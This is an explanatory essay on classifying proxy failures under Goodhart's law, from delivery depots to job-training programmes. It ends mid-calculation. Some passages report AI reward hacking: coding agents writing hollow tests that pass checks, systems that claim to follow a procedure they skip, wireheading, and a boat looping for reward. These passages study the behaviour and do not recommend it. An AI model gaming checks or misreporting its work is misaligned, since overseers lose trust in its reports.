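# Classifying a proxy failure by how it began or by how it ended

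## What is a proxy failure, and what kinds are there?

A proxy failure occurs when rewarding or selecting on a measure leads it to diverge from the goal it stands in for. Such failures occur in schools, markets, hospitals, evolution and machine learning, and writers in those fields have given the pattern several names, the best known of which is Goodhart's law. One problem in classifying these failures is what to call one whose cause changes partway through.

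Suppose a delivery company wants satisfied customers and pays a yearly bonus to the depot with the highest average customer rating. In the first year, a small depot with about average service wins with only forty ratings, most of them from people who happened to be in a good mood. The next year its luck runs out, its rating drops, and another depot gets the bonus. In the third year the depot manager, who wants the bonus back, asks relatives to post five-star ratings, and the depot wins again. The rating overstated the service in both winning years, but the manager cheated only in the third. One could classify this as a statistical failure that later led to cheating, as a case of cheating that began with a chance error, or as two separate failures at the same depot.

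### Goal, proxy, regulator and agent

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2024) describes such cases with four terms. The goal is the state of affairs that someone wants to bring about. The regulator is whoever or whatever pursues that goal by rewarding or selecting others, called the agents. The proxy is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses, in place of the goal, to decide which of them to reward or select. In the delivery company, head office is the regulator, customer satisfaction is the goal, the average rating is the proxy, and the depots and their staff are the agents.

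Their opening example is a bounty on rats. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for each corpse. When the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying one cent per tail and let anyone take part. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear in the streets, perhaps because people had let them go to breed. Some residents also farmed rats. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged. The colonial government was the regulator, its goal was a smaller rat population, the proxy was tails, and the agents were the people who delivered them.

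None of the roles requires a human, or even a mind, so a proxy failure requires no intent. When peahens choose mates by plumage, the peahens are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents, plumage is the proxy, and healthy offspring are the goal, though the peahens need not have that goal in mind. An agent can be entirely passive, as long as it has more than one way of producing the proxy. A proxy failure can also be partial, since John and colleagues model the term on "market failure", which covers partial shortfalls as well as collapses.

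Regulators use proxies because they often cannot observe the goal directly. Officials in Hanoi could not continuously count the city's rats, and even a good census would not have shown whom to pay. Nobody can foresee every way in which a measure might diverge from its goal, either. A regulator also needs some way of ranking options to choose between them consistently, which pushes it towards a single score.

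On this account, two conditions together create pressure towards failure. The regulator's feedback must matter to the agents, and the system must be complex enough to contain ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal equally. For example, a five-star review from a relative raises ratings without raising satisfaction, whereas good service raises both. John and colleagues expect the pressure to grow with the complexity of the system, but say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing. The pressure does not guarantee failure, because some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents cannot fake them, and some regulators cannot survive a bad proxy for long.

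Whether a proxy has failed depends on who fills which role. For the depot manager, the rating scheme worked very well in the third year. In reply to critics, John and colleagues argue that a proxy fails or succeeds only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and that no single choice is the correct one.

### From one law to four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The paper was reprinted as a chapter, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with spreading it. Strathern's *'Improving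 ratings'* (1997) was about the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart's sentence is narrower than the popular form, which applies to any measure and any target. His concerned regularities that were real while they lasted but, as *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains, depended heavily on the institutions of the period when the statistics were collected. Neither sentence specifies a mechanism, so neither helps much with the depot.

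Scott Garrabrant proposed the usual list of four mechanisms in an online post in December 2017. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, revised 2019) gives a simple formal model of each and splits some of them further. In its basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal but sees only a proxy, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on it. Regressional and extremal failure can follow from that selection alone. Causal failure also requires the regulator to intervene in the world, and adversarial failure requires a second party with goals of its own. The four are defined separately but often occur together.

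#### Regressional failure

Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. High scorers tend to be both good and lucky, so their scores overstate how good they are. An employer who hires the best of two hundred interviewees will usually find the new hire a little less impressive at work than in the interview, even if nobody exaggerated. This is also called slippage.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the goal and the error be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

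proxy = goal + error.

Suppose someone scores 3. Goal and error have the same distribution, so nothing in the score indicates which of them contributed more, and on average each contributed half. The expected goal is 1.5. The general rule, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state and prove, multiplies the score by the goal's share of the total variance (when both means are zero):

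expected goal = 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5.

With an error variance of 4, the same score would imply an expected goal of 0.6, and with an error variance of 0.25, it would imply 2.4. The small depot was a likely winner because an average of forty ratings has a hundred times the error variance of an average of four thousand.

The measure in this example has no bias, since its errors cancel across the whole population. The overstatement appears only among the top scorers, where it is large. Fewer than one in fifty of the people who score exactly 3 have a goal value of 3 or more. Picking the highest scorer is still the best policy, because a score of 4 implies an expected goal value of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable wherever the proxy is inexact.

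How much harm slippage can do depends on the distribution of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi study what happens to the goal as the threshold on the proxy rises without limit. If the goal and error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising too. Among those above the threshold, the correlation between goal and proxy falls towards zero, so the proxy becomes a poor guide for ranking them, but raising the threshold still increases the expected goal. They call this outcome "benign".

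They also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed (enormous values are rare but not very rare) and large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal. As the proxy rises, the expected goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. The link between error and goal matters to this result, because earlier researchers who assumed a heavy-tailed error independent of a light-tailed goal found a milder outcome, in which the expected goal levels off below its maximum. Neither model contains an adversary, so a high proxy score alongside a very low goal value is not, by itself, evidence that anyone cheated.

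#### Extremal failure

Selection can also reach a range of proxy values where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, someone may notice at home that plants in wetter soil are healthier. If they then choose the wettest pot in the garden centre, they may buy a plant with rotting roots.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The regulator's model of the relation between proxy and goal may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, with an error too small to notice until selection reaches more extreme values. Or the relation itself may change at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge that reads correctly up to its design limit and too low above it is a fair guide to storm damage on most days, but not in a hurricane.

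#### Causal failure

In this kind of failure, an intervention raises the proxy without raising the goal, or breaks the link between them. For example, someone who wants a warmer room might hold a candle under the thermometer.

This can happen even when someone correctly understood how things stood beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. The model may be accurate at first, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and make the model wrong. Less drastic interventions weaken a link without cutting it. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skill may raise their scores on two tests, and afterwards the score on one is likely to be a worse guide to the score on the other.

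#### Adversarial failure

In adversarial failure, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the proxy to diverge from the regulator's goal. For example, some job applicants learn which words a firm's screening software looks for and paste them into their CVs. The agent may have had its own aims before the regulator arrived, or the regulator may have created them by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a story, which they treat as possibly apocryphal, about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Hanoi's rat farmers are another example.

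Adversarial failure is a wider category than cheating. It requires an agent with different goals, but the agent need not realise what is happening to the measure. For example, a driver who wants the bonus might remember to ask cheerful customers for a rating but forget to ask grumpy ones, and so weaken the link between ratings and service without thinking about it. Manipulation is a narrower category, in which someone raises the proxy knowing that this does not serve the goal, as in the case of the depot manager's relatives.

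### What the labels depend on

The same act can be classified differently depending on the role of the person who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a teacher who alters pupils' grades. The failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator, meaning the person who uses grades to track learning, and adversarial if the teacher is an agent whom a school board judges by those grades, even though the grade book looks the same in both cases.

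Measurements are also not always enough to identify the kind of failure. Gao and colleagues applied the four kinds to an early experiment on language models. They trained small reward models (programs that score answers as a proxy for what people prefer) to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the true goal, and then optimised answers against the small ones. The true score first rose and later fell. Slippage with well-behaved error cannot produce a fall on its own, so they concluded that either the error was not well behaved or another kind of failure was at work. They thought extremal failure was the main cause.

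They used answer length as an example. If longer answers are better up to a point, and the optimisation goes past that point, the failure is extremal. If length and quality merely share a cause, such as how much information the answer contains, padding an answer doesn't improve it at any length, and the failure is causal. They expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their data, so telling the two apart would take knowledge of the mechanism as well as the curve. They set adversarial failure aside because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a proxy actively.

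John and colleagues offer a coarser division that is sometimes easier to apply. Regressional and extremal failures are problems of inference, because the relation between proxy and goal stays the same but the regulator has moved to a part of it where the proxy is a worse guide. Causal and adversarial failures are problems of control, in which somebody's action changes the relation itself. The depot's first win was a problem of inference, since ratings still meant what they always had and the depot's rating that year was lucky. Its second win was a problem of control, since by the third year the manager had changed where ratings came from.

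### Origin and final mechanism

In a case like this, "the kind of failure" can mean two things. An origin label names the mechanism at work when the failure began. The depot's is regressional, because luck in a small sample produced the first undeserved bonus. A final-mechanism label names the mechanism that causes most of the damage once the failure has fully developed, which for the depot is adversarial.

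A failure begins when the regulator starts to reward or select on the proxy and the two diverge as a result. The ratings were noisy before head office attached a bonus to them, but noise in a measure that nobody acts on is not yet a proxy failure. The final mechanism is the one that contributes most to the divergence at the end, even if another mechanism appeared later. Suppose that in the third year the relatives had lifted the depot's average by a tenth of a star while another run of luck lifted it by four tenths. The manager would still have cheated, but the final-mechanism label would be regressional because luck caused most of the increase. An origin label requires evidence about the early history, which may be thin. Applying a final-mechanism label means estimating how much each mechanism contributes, and that estimate is provisional while the failure is still developing.

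The answer also depends on what counts as one case. If the agent is the depot, a single failure lasts all three years and changes its mechanism. If the agent is the manager, and a new manager took over after the second year, it is more natural to see two failures, each with one mechanism and one label. The label based on how a failure began differs from the label based on how it ended only when the mechanism changes. How common such failures are depends partly on whether honest slippage tends to turn into manipulation.

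## Can one failure belong to several kinds at once?

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, an adversarial failure always works through at least one of the other three kinds. A failure can therefore be slippage and manipulation at once, so strictly speaking, slippage doesn't turn into manipulation.

### How an agent does its damage

One of their models involves no tampering. The regulator's proxy is the goal plus an error, as in the slippage example. The agent knows which proxy the regulator will use and can influence which options the regulator sees. It favours options where the product of its own goal and the regulator's error is large.

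Suppose a recruitment agency earns a bigger fee on some candidates than on others, and has learned which candidates interview better than they work. It forwards those who are well above average in both the fee they bring and how much better they interview than they work. (The product of the two deviations from average is also large for candidates far below average on both, but the employer turns those down.) The employer hires the best interviewee, as usual, and ends up with a worse employee and a larger bill. No candidate lied and nobody changed the interview scores. This is ordinary slippage that an agent has made worse.

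An agent can use extremal failure too. If a garden centre notices that customers pick the wettest pot, it can overwater the plants it most wants to get rid of. Hanoi's rat farmers used causal failure instead, by producing tails without reducing the number of rats. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the ordinary cobra effect as "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation", so they give that case two of their own labels.

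The same reading applies to the teacher who alters grades. Altering a grade does nothing for learning, so the failure is causal in form whether the teacher is the regulator or an agent. When the teacher answers to a school board, the failure is also adversarial.

Manheim and Garrabrant's opening summary defines causal failure by an action of the regulator and adversarial failure by an action of an agent, which makes the two seem mutually exclusive. The detailed treatment later in the paper is a more useful guide because it allows agents to produce causal effects, so one failure can be both.

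### Form, producer and knowledge

The list mixes answers to three questions. The first is in what statistical way the proxy and the goal diverge. The second is whether anyone's action, beyond the regulator's own selection, created the gap, and if so, whose. The third is what that person knew or intended.

"Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe a failure's form, while "adversarial" mainly identifies who produced it. No label in the list is specifically for knowledge, but one of the two adversarial subtypes requires it. Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial misalignment by an agent who acts knowing how the regulator will select, whereas their cobra effects require only that a reward has changed what the agent wants. The term "manipulation" indicates that the agent acted knowingly.

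| Case | Form | Producer | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small depot wins on a lucky run of ratings | Regressional | Nobody | None |
| A customer buys the wettest plant | Extremal | Nobody | None |
| Someone heats the thermometer to warm the room | Causal | Regulator | Mistaken |
| A driver forgets to ask grumpy customers for ratings | Causal | Agent | Unaware |
| An agency forwards candidates who interview too well | Regressional | Agent | Aware |
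| A manager's relatives post five-star ratings | Causal | Agent | Aware |

The driver and the depot manager differ only in the last column. The lucky depot and the recruitment agency have only their form in common.

People who assign each failure to only one kind on the list can get stuck. One early user tried to classify the habit of treating other people's agreement as a sign of being right, which can mislead because powerful people get more agreement whether or not they are right. The user called this failure adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again. Much of the difficulty disappears if the answer can have several parts. Power raises agreement without raising accuracy, the people who defer create the gap between the two, and some of them may not notice that they are deferring.

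### What the scores can reveal

Two kinds of failure can also sit inside one number. In the earlier example, where goal and error each have variance 1, a score of 3 implies an expected goal of 1.5. Now suppose every agent uses some trick that adds 2 to its score:

proxy = goal + error + 2.

A score of 5 is an honest 3 with 2 on top, so the expected goal is still 1.5. The gap between score and goal has grown from 1.5 to 3.5:

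gap = 5 − 1.5 = 2 (manipulation) + 1.5 (slippage).

The old slippage is all still there. Only its share has changed, from the whole gap to 43% of it.

Manipulation now contributes more than slippage, so the final-mechanism label for this score is adversarial. But slippage grows with the score, while the contribution from manipulation stays the same. Both contribute 2 at a score of 6, and slippage contributes 2.5 at a score of 7. The same scheme in the same year would then get an adversarial label for some winners and a regressional label for the most extreme ones.

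The size of the gap may also be the wrong measure of damage. If everyone adds 2, the ranking stays the same and the regulator picks the same agents. A regulator who knows this can subtract 2 to recover the original scores. Economists have more general versions of this result. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point to a standard signalling model in which more deserving agents also find it easier to raise their scores. Everyone exaggerates, but each type of agent settles on a different score, so the regulator can still tell the types apart.

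*Photons = Tokens* (2026) models an optimiser that picks the best-scoring of many candidates, and part of the gain in score does not carry over to the goal. The paper calls that part "gaming waste", though nobody in the model games anything. By that usage, the 1.5 of innocent slippage would count as gaming.

Agents rarely all cheat to the same extent, however. Let manipulation vary independently of goal and error, with mean 0 and variance 2, where 0 stands for the typical amount and a negative value means less cheating than usual. A score of 3 now implies

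expected goal = 3 × 1 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.75.

Manipulation accounts for 1.5 of the 2.25 gap, and honest error accounts for the other 0.75. But a measure that nobody manipulated, with an error variance of 3, would produce the same spread of scores and the same relation between scores and goals. Even a regulator who later learned every agent's true goal value could not tell from those numbers which situation had occurred.

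The problem gets worse if the weakest agents cheat the most, which is plausible because they have the most to gain. If manipulation still has a variance of 2 but now has a covariance of −1 with the goal (a correlation of about −0.7), the covariance between proxy and goal is 1 − 1 = 0. The expected goal is then 0 at every score, including 3. The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 2, the same as before anyone cheated. A regulator who looked only at the distribution of scores would see the same bell curve as in the honest year and miss that the scores no longer predict the goal.

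So the scores alone cannot settle the label. Changing the stakes can help. In Frankel and Kartik's model, each agent has a "natural action", which is the score it would get if nothing depended on scores, and a "gaming ability". The score is

score = natural action + m × β × gaming ability,

where β is how strongly the reward depends on the score and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. If all agents had the same gaming ability, the regulator could subtract it. Because they differ, a high score may mean either a good agent or a good gamer. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) had already shown that, as incentives grow, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

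In the example with independent manipulation, halving β would halve every agent's manipulation and cut its variance from 2 to 0.5. The variance of the scores would fall from 4 to 2.5, and a score of 3 would imply an expected goal of 1.2, up from 0.75. If the extra variance had been honest error, neither figure would change. This test shows whether agents respond to the reward, but not whether they know what they are doing, because the forgetful driver might also forget less if the bonus were smaller. To establish that they know, an investigator needs other evidence, such as internal messages or attempts at concealment.

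The distinction also affects how much a regulator should discount scores. A regulator facing honest error should discount each score only by the amount estimated from the data. Frankel and Kartik prove that when agents game the scores, the best linear rule discounts them further. In their illustration, a naive regulator starts by giving scores a weight of 1. Agents respond, the regulator re-estimates, and the weight settles at 0.7. The regulator would do better to commit to 0.6, even though the data would then seem to justify 0.75, because the lower weight makes gaming less worthwhile and the scores more informative. Their model assumes that gaming produces nothing of value in itself.

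In Frankel and Kartik's model, the gap depends on the agents as well as on the proxy. The same scoring rule is perfectly informative when agents are equally good at gaming and misleading when they aren't. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the gap as "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". Intent makes no difference to the form, but this description leaves out the effect of differences in the agents' gaming ability.

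### Objections to the four kinds

An early critic of the list, on the forum LessWrong, complained that "adversarial" was too broad and that its definition referred to agents while the other definitions were statistical. It is hard to prove that categories defined in different terms don't overlap, or that together they cover every case. The critic later accepted the mixture, doubting that any single formalism could cover the whole subject, but still wanted to divide the adversarial kind further. For example, executives who inflate their earnings reports corrupt the information that reaches the regulator. A robot that learns to walk out of a room, because ending the exercise early lowers its reward less than risking penalties would, reports nothing false and is responding to a badly designed reward.

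Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged that the adversarial kind was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also argued that every failure among several agents is at bottom a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. This is a good defence of the category, but it implies that conflict between agents is a cause of the other three kinds rather than a fourth kind alongside them.

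The critic also objected that regressional failure isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse under pressure, but in the simplest cases of regressional failure the regularity holds. The tallest person available is unlikely to be the best basketball player, but very tall people are still better at basketball on average than moderately tall ones. Height is an imperfect guide both before and after anyone selects on it. The critic preferred to reserve the law for failures beyond this unavoidable error, but granted that the size of that error can surprise people.

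Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of this by noting that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, but they still treat regressional failure as the most fundamental kind. Whether they should depends largely on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how fast a proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the top scorers. The loss is extremely slow when errors are normally distributed. Their rule of thumb is that if the error's standard deviation is a quarter of the goal's, the proxy remains a decent guide until the regulator selects more harshly than about one in 3,000, so the critic is right about cases like this.

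The result is different when errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, so that huge errors are fairly common. As selection gets harsher, the expected goal rises at first, then drops back to where it would have been with no selection. Along the way, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers turns negative. They suggest that for errors of this type, even an overall correlation of 0.9 may not justify selecting anything narrower than about the top half. This collapse can happen without an agent, so excluding all regressional failures from Goodhart's law would be too broad.

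Attempts to fit the four kinds into other schemes keep running into trouble with the adversarial one. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, started from a scheme for AI safety problems that compares what a designer ideally wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system's behaviour reveals. They added two intermediate steps, the best proxy available in the chosen formalism and the code that actually runs. They then assigned kinds to the gaps between steps:

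- Regressional failure lies between the ideal and the best available proxy.
- Extremal failure lies between the best available proxy and the written objective. Their example is a simulated racing boat that circles to hit the same reward blocks repeatedly and never finishes the course.
- Causal failure lies between the written objective and the running code, as when a program that should deliver diamonds alters its reward function to pay for rocks.

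They could not match adversarial failure to a difference of its own, because an adversary can exploit any of these differences. They were also unsure that they had drawn the line between regressional and extremal failure correctly, since a poor choice of formalism can cause systematic errors that look extremal.

Even a co-inventor of the list has found cases hard to classify. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of the source of its own reward. They suggest that it might be extremal, because the highest-scoring actions belong to an unusual cluster that includes seizing the reward. It might also be causal, because seizing the reward breaks its link to desired behaviour, or it might be a fifth kind. Wireheading could be both extremal and causal, and neither label specifies who is responsible.

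*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, proposed a replacement in March 2025 that explicitly separates some of the questions. It treats every such failure as a mistake about causes and classifies it separately by what the regulator got wrong and why. The regulator may be wrong about which variables affect which, the shape of the dependence, or the distribution of chance factors. The mistake may arise because its beliefs were false from the start, the world changed, or its own intervention changed the world.

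Mateusz re-sorts Garrabrant's kinds so that causal failure is a mistake about which variables affect which, and extremal failure is a mistake about the shape of the dependence. Mateusz puts adversarial failure on the other scale, as a special case of a changed world. That supports treating adversarial failure as an answer to a different question, but it also puts a cheating depot manager in the same category as a change in the weather, and neither scale distinguishes cases by what the agent knew. Many cobra effects would fit better under the regulator's own intervention, since the reward gave the agent its motive.

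### What recent formal work does with the list

Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 have neither settled on the four kinds nor replaced them. Some keep the labels but change their meaning. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. For example, a system may write that it will read each file individually and then read them all in one batch. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which it had done. The paper proves a theorem about rewards that depend only on the text and presents it as a case of regressional failure, which it describes as a correlation that breaks at the optimum. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional failure, however, the relation between the score and the goal holds, and the score only overstates how well the goal is met.

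*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the labels to AI coding agents, but its examples of extremal and causal failure describe nearly the same behaviour. In the extremal example, an agent told to maximise test coverage writes trivial tests that run through the code without checking its logic. In the causal example, an agent told to add tests writes ones that pass without the development work that normally makes tests a sign of good code. The paper also classes 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations as extremal, though an agent that passes a check without building the required software could equally well count as a causal case, and perhaps an adversarial one.

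Other researchers grade the outcome and leave the cause aside. Majka and El-Mhamdi define four grades by what happens as the threshold on the proxy rises without limit:

- **No Goodhart:** the proxy stays correlated with the goal among those selected, and the expected goal goes to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation disappears, but the expected goal still goes to its maximum.
- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
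- **Strong:** the expected goal falls to its minimum.

They name adversarial behaviour as a subject for future research. Causality is starting to return to this line of work and is a central question in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses different variables, namely how capable the agent is and how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless that information is astronomically large, whereas an agent with sufficiently limited abilities can do some good with any amount of information.

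Papers do not yet agree on the grades either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called their bounded goal with power-law error a strong case because the correlation turns negative. By the 2025 definitions it is weak, because the expected goal ends up at its average, not its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" for cases in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had proved that, for power-law distributions, the correlation approaches 1 in such cases, and Majka and El-Mhamdi would not count that as a Goodhart effect.

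Even if the definitions were stable, a failure's grade would not show whether an agent caused it. Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case involves no agent, while the trick that adds 2 to every score is graded benign even though every score involves cheating.

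## Is there a usual path from honest slippage to manipulation?

The delivery depot went from a lucky win to fake reviews in three years. Writers on performance measures often describe a similar path as normal, where a measure starts out honest but imperfect and people gradually learn to exploit it. If that were right, most mature proxy failures would be classified one way by origin and another way by final mechanism.

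### The staged claim

The strongest form of the claim is that failures usually go through five stages in the same order. Suppose a town council funds its libraries based on how many loans they make.

1. The measure is a fair but imperfect guide. Good libraries mostly lend more books, though a branch next to a school lends more than its service deserves.
2. Staff shift effort to what counts. They buy more thrillers and close the homework club, which produces no loans.
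3. Staff learn which levers move the score. They notice that the computer counts each renewal as a new loan.
4. Staff manipulate the score by renewing books that nobody has asked to renew.
5. The council finds out and stops counting renewals. The new measure is imperfect too, so the process starts again.

Each stage leads to the next only under certain conditions. Effort shifts only if the funding matters to the staff and they can choose what to work on. Staff learn what raises the score only if they can see how their actions affect it and the measure stays the same for long enough. Knowing about renewals leads to manipulation only if fake loans are easier to produce than real ones and the staff are willing to risk getting caught. The council redesigns the measure only if it discovers the trick and has something better to count.

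Under these conditions, the full path would be usual only if each stage led to the next in a large majority of cases. If each did so 80% of the time, about half of all failures would reach manipulation (0.8³ = 0.51) and 41% would reach a redesign (0.8⁴).

The claim is also that honest slippage comes before manipulation. Everyone agrees that people sometimes shift effort and sometimes cheat, so evidence for a path would have to show the order. It would be a dated record with an early period in which the score and the goal diverged although nobody was exploiting the measure.

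### Four causes and an arms race

The management researchers Meyer and Gupta argued in 1994 that performance measures "run down" over time, which sounds like a sequence of stages. Their account, as summarised by van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, lists four processes:

- Positive learning: people become so good at the work that the measure no longer picks out poor performance.
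- Perverse learning: people find out which parts of their work the measure covers, and use this to manipulate their assessments.
- Selection: better performers replace poor ones, so those who remain differ little.
- Suppression: people ignore differences in performance.

These are parallel causes. An organisation can replace its weakest staff without anyone learning anything, and perverse learning can begin where nobody has improved. Only perverse learning resembles the staged claim, and it merges two of the stages, because the example given is people putting all their effort into what the measure covers.

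A measure can even run down because things are going well. Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, notes that when people improve what a measure covers, the differences between their scores usually shrink, whether or not their real performance has improved. In the slippage example, a score 3 points above average implied performance 1.5 points above average. If the weak performers catch up, so that the goal variance falls from 1 to 0.25, the same score implies only

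3 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.6.

The score has become a much poorer guide, although performance is better than before and nobody cheated.

The same article also distinguishes unintended failures from deliberate ones, which comes closer to the staged claim. Its example of an unintended failure is the percentage of crimes that the Dutch police solved. The percentage fell because crime had changed, even though more offenders were being arrested and punished than before. For example, the police were catching more groups who had committed a single crime together, so there were fewer solved crimes per offender. The deliberate example is from the British National Health Service, which had agreed that no patient should wait more than two years for an operation. The wait was measured from the first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed consultations, which reduced reported waits but not real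 ones.

According to van Thiel and Leeuw, a deliberate failure can occur only where the conditions for an unintended one are also present. Those conditions can exist without having yet caused an unintended failure, so the claim leaves open whether manipulation starts before or after honest slippage.

Following earlier work by McCoy and Haig, John and colleagues describe an arms race they call the "proxy treadmill". Agents find easier ways to produce the proxy, and the regulator responds by demanding more of it or adding new requirements. John and colleagues expect this to make the system unstable, raise the level of the proxy and make the proxy more elaborate. All three can happen at once.

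One of their examples is pregnancy in primates and horses. Mothers' bodies originally used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a mimic of it. Over several rounds, embryos came to produce huge amounts of the mimic, mothers' bodies came to require those amounts, and mutations made the hormone last longer in the blood. Embryos have no intentions, so this can go on for any number of rounds without becoming manipulation.

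Races between people do not always end in a redesign either. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. John and colleagues note that some proxies inflate and then fail completely, while others settle at a less informative level.

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, come closest to describing the full cycle. In their account, a federal agency sets performance measures, local managers learn to game them, and the agency discovers this and changes the measures, which may set off new gaming. But this loop has no separate period of honest slippage, because the managers' first step is learning to game the measures.

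### How agents learn which corners to cut

The staged claim holds only if people who start out honest acquire the knowledge they later exploit. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) models two ways this might happen.

They call one of them learning by shirking. A worker's job has two tasks, and the firm wants both done. The firm sees the worker's output and one performance measure. The measure is more sensitive to one task, the "critical" one, but at the start neither the firm nor the worker knows which task that is. A worker who does both tasks always gets a good output and a good score. A worker who does only the critical task may get both by luck, but one who does only the other task always gets a bad score.

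Suppose that half-done work still produces a good output 80% of the time, and that doing only the critical task produces a good score 75% of the time. A worker who skips a task at random has an even chance of having kept the critical one, so the chance of getting away with it is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3.

A worker who gets away with skipping a task also learns which task is critical, because skipping the critical one always leads to a bad score. The next attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, twice as high as before. If the firm switches to a new measure, the worker no longer knows which task is critical, and the chance drops back to 0.3.

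In this model the worker cuts corners before knowing which ones are safe to cut. The worker finds out by shirking deliberately, so no innocent period of learning comes first. The staged account differs, because it says people learn first and cheat later.

The best contract in the model also prevents the shirking altogether. If the firm and the worker care enough about their future together, the firm never needs to change the measure. If they care too little, no contract gets both tasks done. In between, if new measures are cheap enough, the firm should replace the measure at random, with the same probability in every period. The worker then does both tasks throughout, because anything learned by shirking might soon be worthless, and redesign prevents manipulation before it starts.

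The other version is closer to the staged claim. The worker has a fixed chance in each period of finding out which task is critical, even while doing the whole job. When workers learn mainly in this way, the firm does best to keep the measure for a set time and then replace it. A worker who finds out early may exploit the measure until it is replaced, which produces the sequence of honest work, knowledge, manipulation and redesign.

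Li and colleagues suggest that the American job-training programme that Courty and Marschke studied may fit this second version better, because managers could learn a lot just by exploring how the government calculated their scores. But when the rules are public, that kind of learning can be very quick, and the honest period may be short. An engineer who can read the official emissions test, for instance, could design a car around it before selling any.

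### The job-training programme

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for poor Americans and others who had serious difficulty finding work. More than 620 local centres ran the programme and had a lot of freedom to decide whom to admit and how to train them. The Department of Labor set performance measures, and centres that did well on them received modest budget increases.

The act's stated goal was to maximise the "return on investment in human capital". For a single trainee, that means the difference between what they go on to earn and what they would have earned without training. Nobody can observe the second figure. An experiment to estimate it at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million.

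So the Department used quicker measures. The most important in the early years was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case, an event officials called termination. The Department adjusted each centre's target for the local job market and the kinds of people it served. Even so, the measure included trainees who would have found a job anyway.

It also let the centre choose the day. This had already caused trouble under the previous programme, set up by the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act. Near its end, the Department introduced similar measures with no money attached, to prepare for the new system. Centres could close cases when they liked, and the Department noticed that some trainees' cases stayed open for two or three years after their last contact. An unemployed trainee didn't lower a centre's score while the case was open, and Courty and Marschke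 conclude that centres were apparently hiding their failures.

Under the 1982 act, the Department therefore made centres close the case of anyone who had received no training for 90 days, which still left managers a window of about three months. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre typically closed the case at once, since many trainees soon lost their jobs. If the trainee was unemployed, the centre waited until the person found work or the window ended, then closed the case. Courty and Marschke report that employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if centres had had to close every case on the day training ended.

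Waiting can be innocent, because staff may be helping someone to look for work. The end of the financial year provides better evidence. Each centre's score was reset then, and a centre could have unemployed people on its books who had finished training but were still within the 90 days. Suppose a centre has a target of 64% and has closed 200 cases, 130 of them with jobs, which gives it a rate of 65%. It also has ten of these unemployed people. Closing their cases now would lower its rate to

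130 / 210 = 62%

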